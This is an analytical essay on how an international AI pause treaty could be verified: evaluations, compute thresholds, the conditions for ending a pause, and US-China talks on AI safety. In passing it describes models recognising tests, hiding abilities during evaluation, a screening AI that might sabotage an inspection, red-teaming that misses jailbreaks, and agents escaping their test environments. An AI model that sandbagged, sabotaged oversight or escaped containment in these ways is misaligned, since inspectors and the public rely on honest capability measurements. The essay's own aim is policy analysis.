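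Evaluations are one of the 28 mechanisms. If a treaty limits both computation and research, models should improve very little, so an unexplained gain suggests that someone is breaking the rules. But Scher lists the mechanisms in rough order of priority, and evaluations come 11th of the 12 for declared organisations. Inspectors need access to the model, newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and researchers can't predict well how much a change in training will improve a model. Scher concludes that a test result can only show that further investigation is needed.

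Tests might be more useful for checking the inspectors' own tools. Scher's list of mechanisms for declared organisations starts with an AI system that screens all their code for forbidden research. Before relying on it, inspectors would have to know that it is capable enough, that programmers can't trick it and that it isn't sabotaging the inspection. Capability evaluations, red teaming and propensity evaluations already address these questions. The inspectors would also have full access to the screening model and would want an accurate result, so they would avoid many of the problems of testing a reluctant host's model.

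The research ban would also have to cover AI systems, which may come to do most AI research. Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models. Evaluations could keep a model off the approved list by showing that it can do AI research, but they couldn't prove that a model was safe to approve. He describes one rule that would require a low score on tests of AI research and limit code to 5% of the training data. If a model hid its ability on the tests, the limit on code might still have kept it from becoming very good at programming.

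*A halt to deployment* could be conditional or complete. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets states deploy a model widely only after testing how much it helps people get weapons of mass destruction. Such a rule can't work without evaluations, but they warn that even a reliably verified score doesn't show whether the threshold for deployment is low enough to prevent harm.

To verify a complete halt to public releases, inspectors would only need to check that public services were still running the old models, for example by comparing hashes or repeating a set of questions. Such a ban would not cover models that a company or ministry uses internally, so it would not have applied to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

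### Lowering the cap as methods improve

A compute threshold becomes less strict every year unless someone lowers it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in three years' time would be as effective as one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. To keep the permitted ability constant, the coalition would have to cut MIRI's limit from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. After a little over four years, the limit would reach 10²², below which the draft treaty requires no monitoring.

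The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they want to restrict research. They hope this would slow the trend, but a single discovery could still leave the limit too high. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

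Tests could help the coalition decide how far to lower the cap. Suppose it keeps reference models that developers trained with old methods, and they score as follows:

| Training computation | Score with old methods |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | 30% |
| 3 × 10²³ | 40% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% |

A developer then trains a new model with 3 × 10²³ operations, and it scores 50%. The new methods need only about a third as much computation to reach that score, so the coalition should cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³.

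The comparison is fair only if every model has the same harness and budget. A better harness would also improve the old models, which a lower cap on training wouldn't prevent. A state that wanted a generous cap would have a reason to make its new models look weak. The coalition would therefore need to elicit the models' capabilities itself and treat the result as the smallest cut that the evidence supports.

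### Declared models and released products

Inspectors could routinely test every declared model trained with more than 10²² operations to check whether it had a forbidden ability and whether the version in use performed like the one they had approved. Protected chips might eventually let them run these tests without seeing the weights. The results would also show what normal progress looks like under the treaty, which would make an unusual model easier to recognise.

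A violation might also show up in a commercial product. A state could hide its best model but use it to write training data for a smaller, declared one, or let a company use an algorithm from a secret laboratory. Inspectors could look for this without the state's permission by buying access to the product like any other customer.

Suppose permitted models of a certain size average 50% on a secret test, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A new model that scored 62% would be three standard deviations above the average. The developer might have a good explanation, such as a better harness, cleaner data or a leaked test question. Inspectors should ask for the training records before accusing anyone, especially since a treaty covering many models will produce some false alarms. If the developer couldn't show how it had achieved the gain, the inspectors would have grounds for interviews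 or a search.

This method works only if cheating improves a product that inspectors can test. It would miss a secret model that a government kept for its armed forces. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective ways to find covert projects. He suggests a reward scheme like that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

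### When may a pause end?

Before agreeing to a pause, governments will want to know how it could end. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose, including several years of success in solving problems in *alignment*, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They also mention a scientific consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project for further development. No single test score could show that the world had met these conditions.

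Finke surveyed how earlier agreements end, including major treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and climate change. None set out specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. He then compared possible conditions for an AI agreement. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't show whether the danger has fallen. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI would be a much more accurate guide, but states would find it harder to agree whether it had happened.

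A treaty could use a red-teaming result as evidence of progress. For example, it might require developers to build a model above a certain level of ability that produces no harmful output when testers attack it, before the treaty's limit is raised. Finke describes a defence that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. They got harmful output in many cases, but none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Under a treaty that relied on the first result, the limit would have risen too early.

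Developers would also work hard to meet the letter of any condition that let them resume training. Finke mentions that if the treaty required a period without AI incidents, an opponent of AI could deliberately cause some to prolong the pause. Even a real absence of incidents during a pause would be only weak evidence that larger models were safe.

During a pause, inspectors can test only models within the limit on training compute, but the decision to end the pause concerns larger models that don't exist yet. Raising the limit in small steps would make this less risky, and Finke envisages gradual increases. If the coalition tripled the limit each time and tested for six months after each step, it would need five steps, or two and a half years, to get from 10²⁴ to at least 10²⁶ operations. Each further increase should go ahead only if the tests find nothing dangerous and the safety research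 also justifies it.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long, so the other parties would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up.

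This plan gives the parties time to develop better tests. But because an extension requires agreement, a state that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposed condition until the limit expired. The parties could prevent this by agreeing at the start that the limit stays in place during a dispute, though fewer states might then sign.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they are far from a treaty like MIRI's. They held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, under the arrangements for their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

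Later that month, President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump made clear that he wanted to share little. He said the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also ruled out slowing American development.

The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI worldwide, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. When a reporter asked the ministry in November about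 an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, it replied that countries shouldn't form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). China might make the same objection to testing standards that American allies wrote without it.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the coming Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue.

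Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, but Bessent's main AI announcement afterwards was that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Neither The Straits Times' report on his interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, nor VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mentions an exchange of testing practices. VOA adds that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

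China's account was more general. Xi said the two sides should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026). The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, UDN reports.

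Evaluations could do little to verify the military agreement. Testers can check whether a model tends to ask a human before it acts, but an army can change the model's instructions or the software around it in minutes. To know who makes the decisions, an inspector would have to see how the army uses the model, and neither government has offered to allow that.

Chips are also a source of tension between the United States and China. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy and was trying to build its own. MIRI's plan relies on tracking new chips through a few manufacturers. If China makes more of its own, the United States will have to rely more on Chinese records or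 on inspections inside Chinese factories.

### Should rivals share their tests?

Exchanging testing practices would help the United States and China find out how far apart their methods are. Their testers would probably disagree more than the allied institutes did in their joint tests, and trial runs on open-weight models would show where. If a crisis later made both governments want a treaty, they would already have some common definitions and a list of known problems.

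The main argument against sharing is that elicitation methods make models more useful. If American testers explained how they got the best performance out of a model in a cyberattack, Chinese hackers could use the same technique with a Chinese model. Explaining how to detect hidden abilities could also help a developer hide them better. The country with the better methods would lose more by sharing them, which fits Trump's reluctance to share while he believes the United States is ahead.

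This argument applies to only some of the material. Inspect and Petri are already public, so the United States would lose little by discussing how to use them on ordinary tasks. It could lose much more by sharing secret cyber tasks, biological weapons questions or unpublished ways of eliciting dangerous abilities.

The risk of false assurance is harder to avoid, because it doesn't depend on what the two sides share. If both governments announced that they tested models before release, the public might wrongly believe that each was checking the other. Each would be testing its own models and choosing what to disclose, and either could have a better model that it never mentioned. In any joint statement, the governments should therefore say which models were tested, who ran the tests and whether the other side could repeat them.

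Containment is probably the best subject to start with. An agent that escapes from a Chinese test could attack an American company, and the reverse is just as possible, so each country benefits if the other's tests are safer. Testers could share checklists for finding routes to the internet and rules for stopping a run, which would reveal little about how to get better performance from a model. They could also agree on how the incident channel would work, including what counts as an incident, how quickly each side must report one and who on each side can shut down a test.
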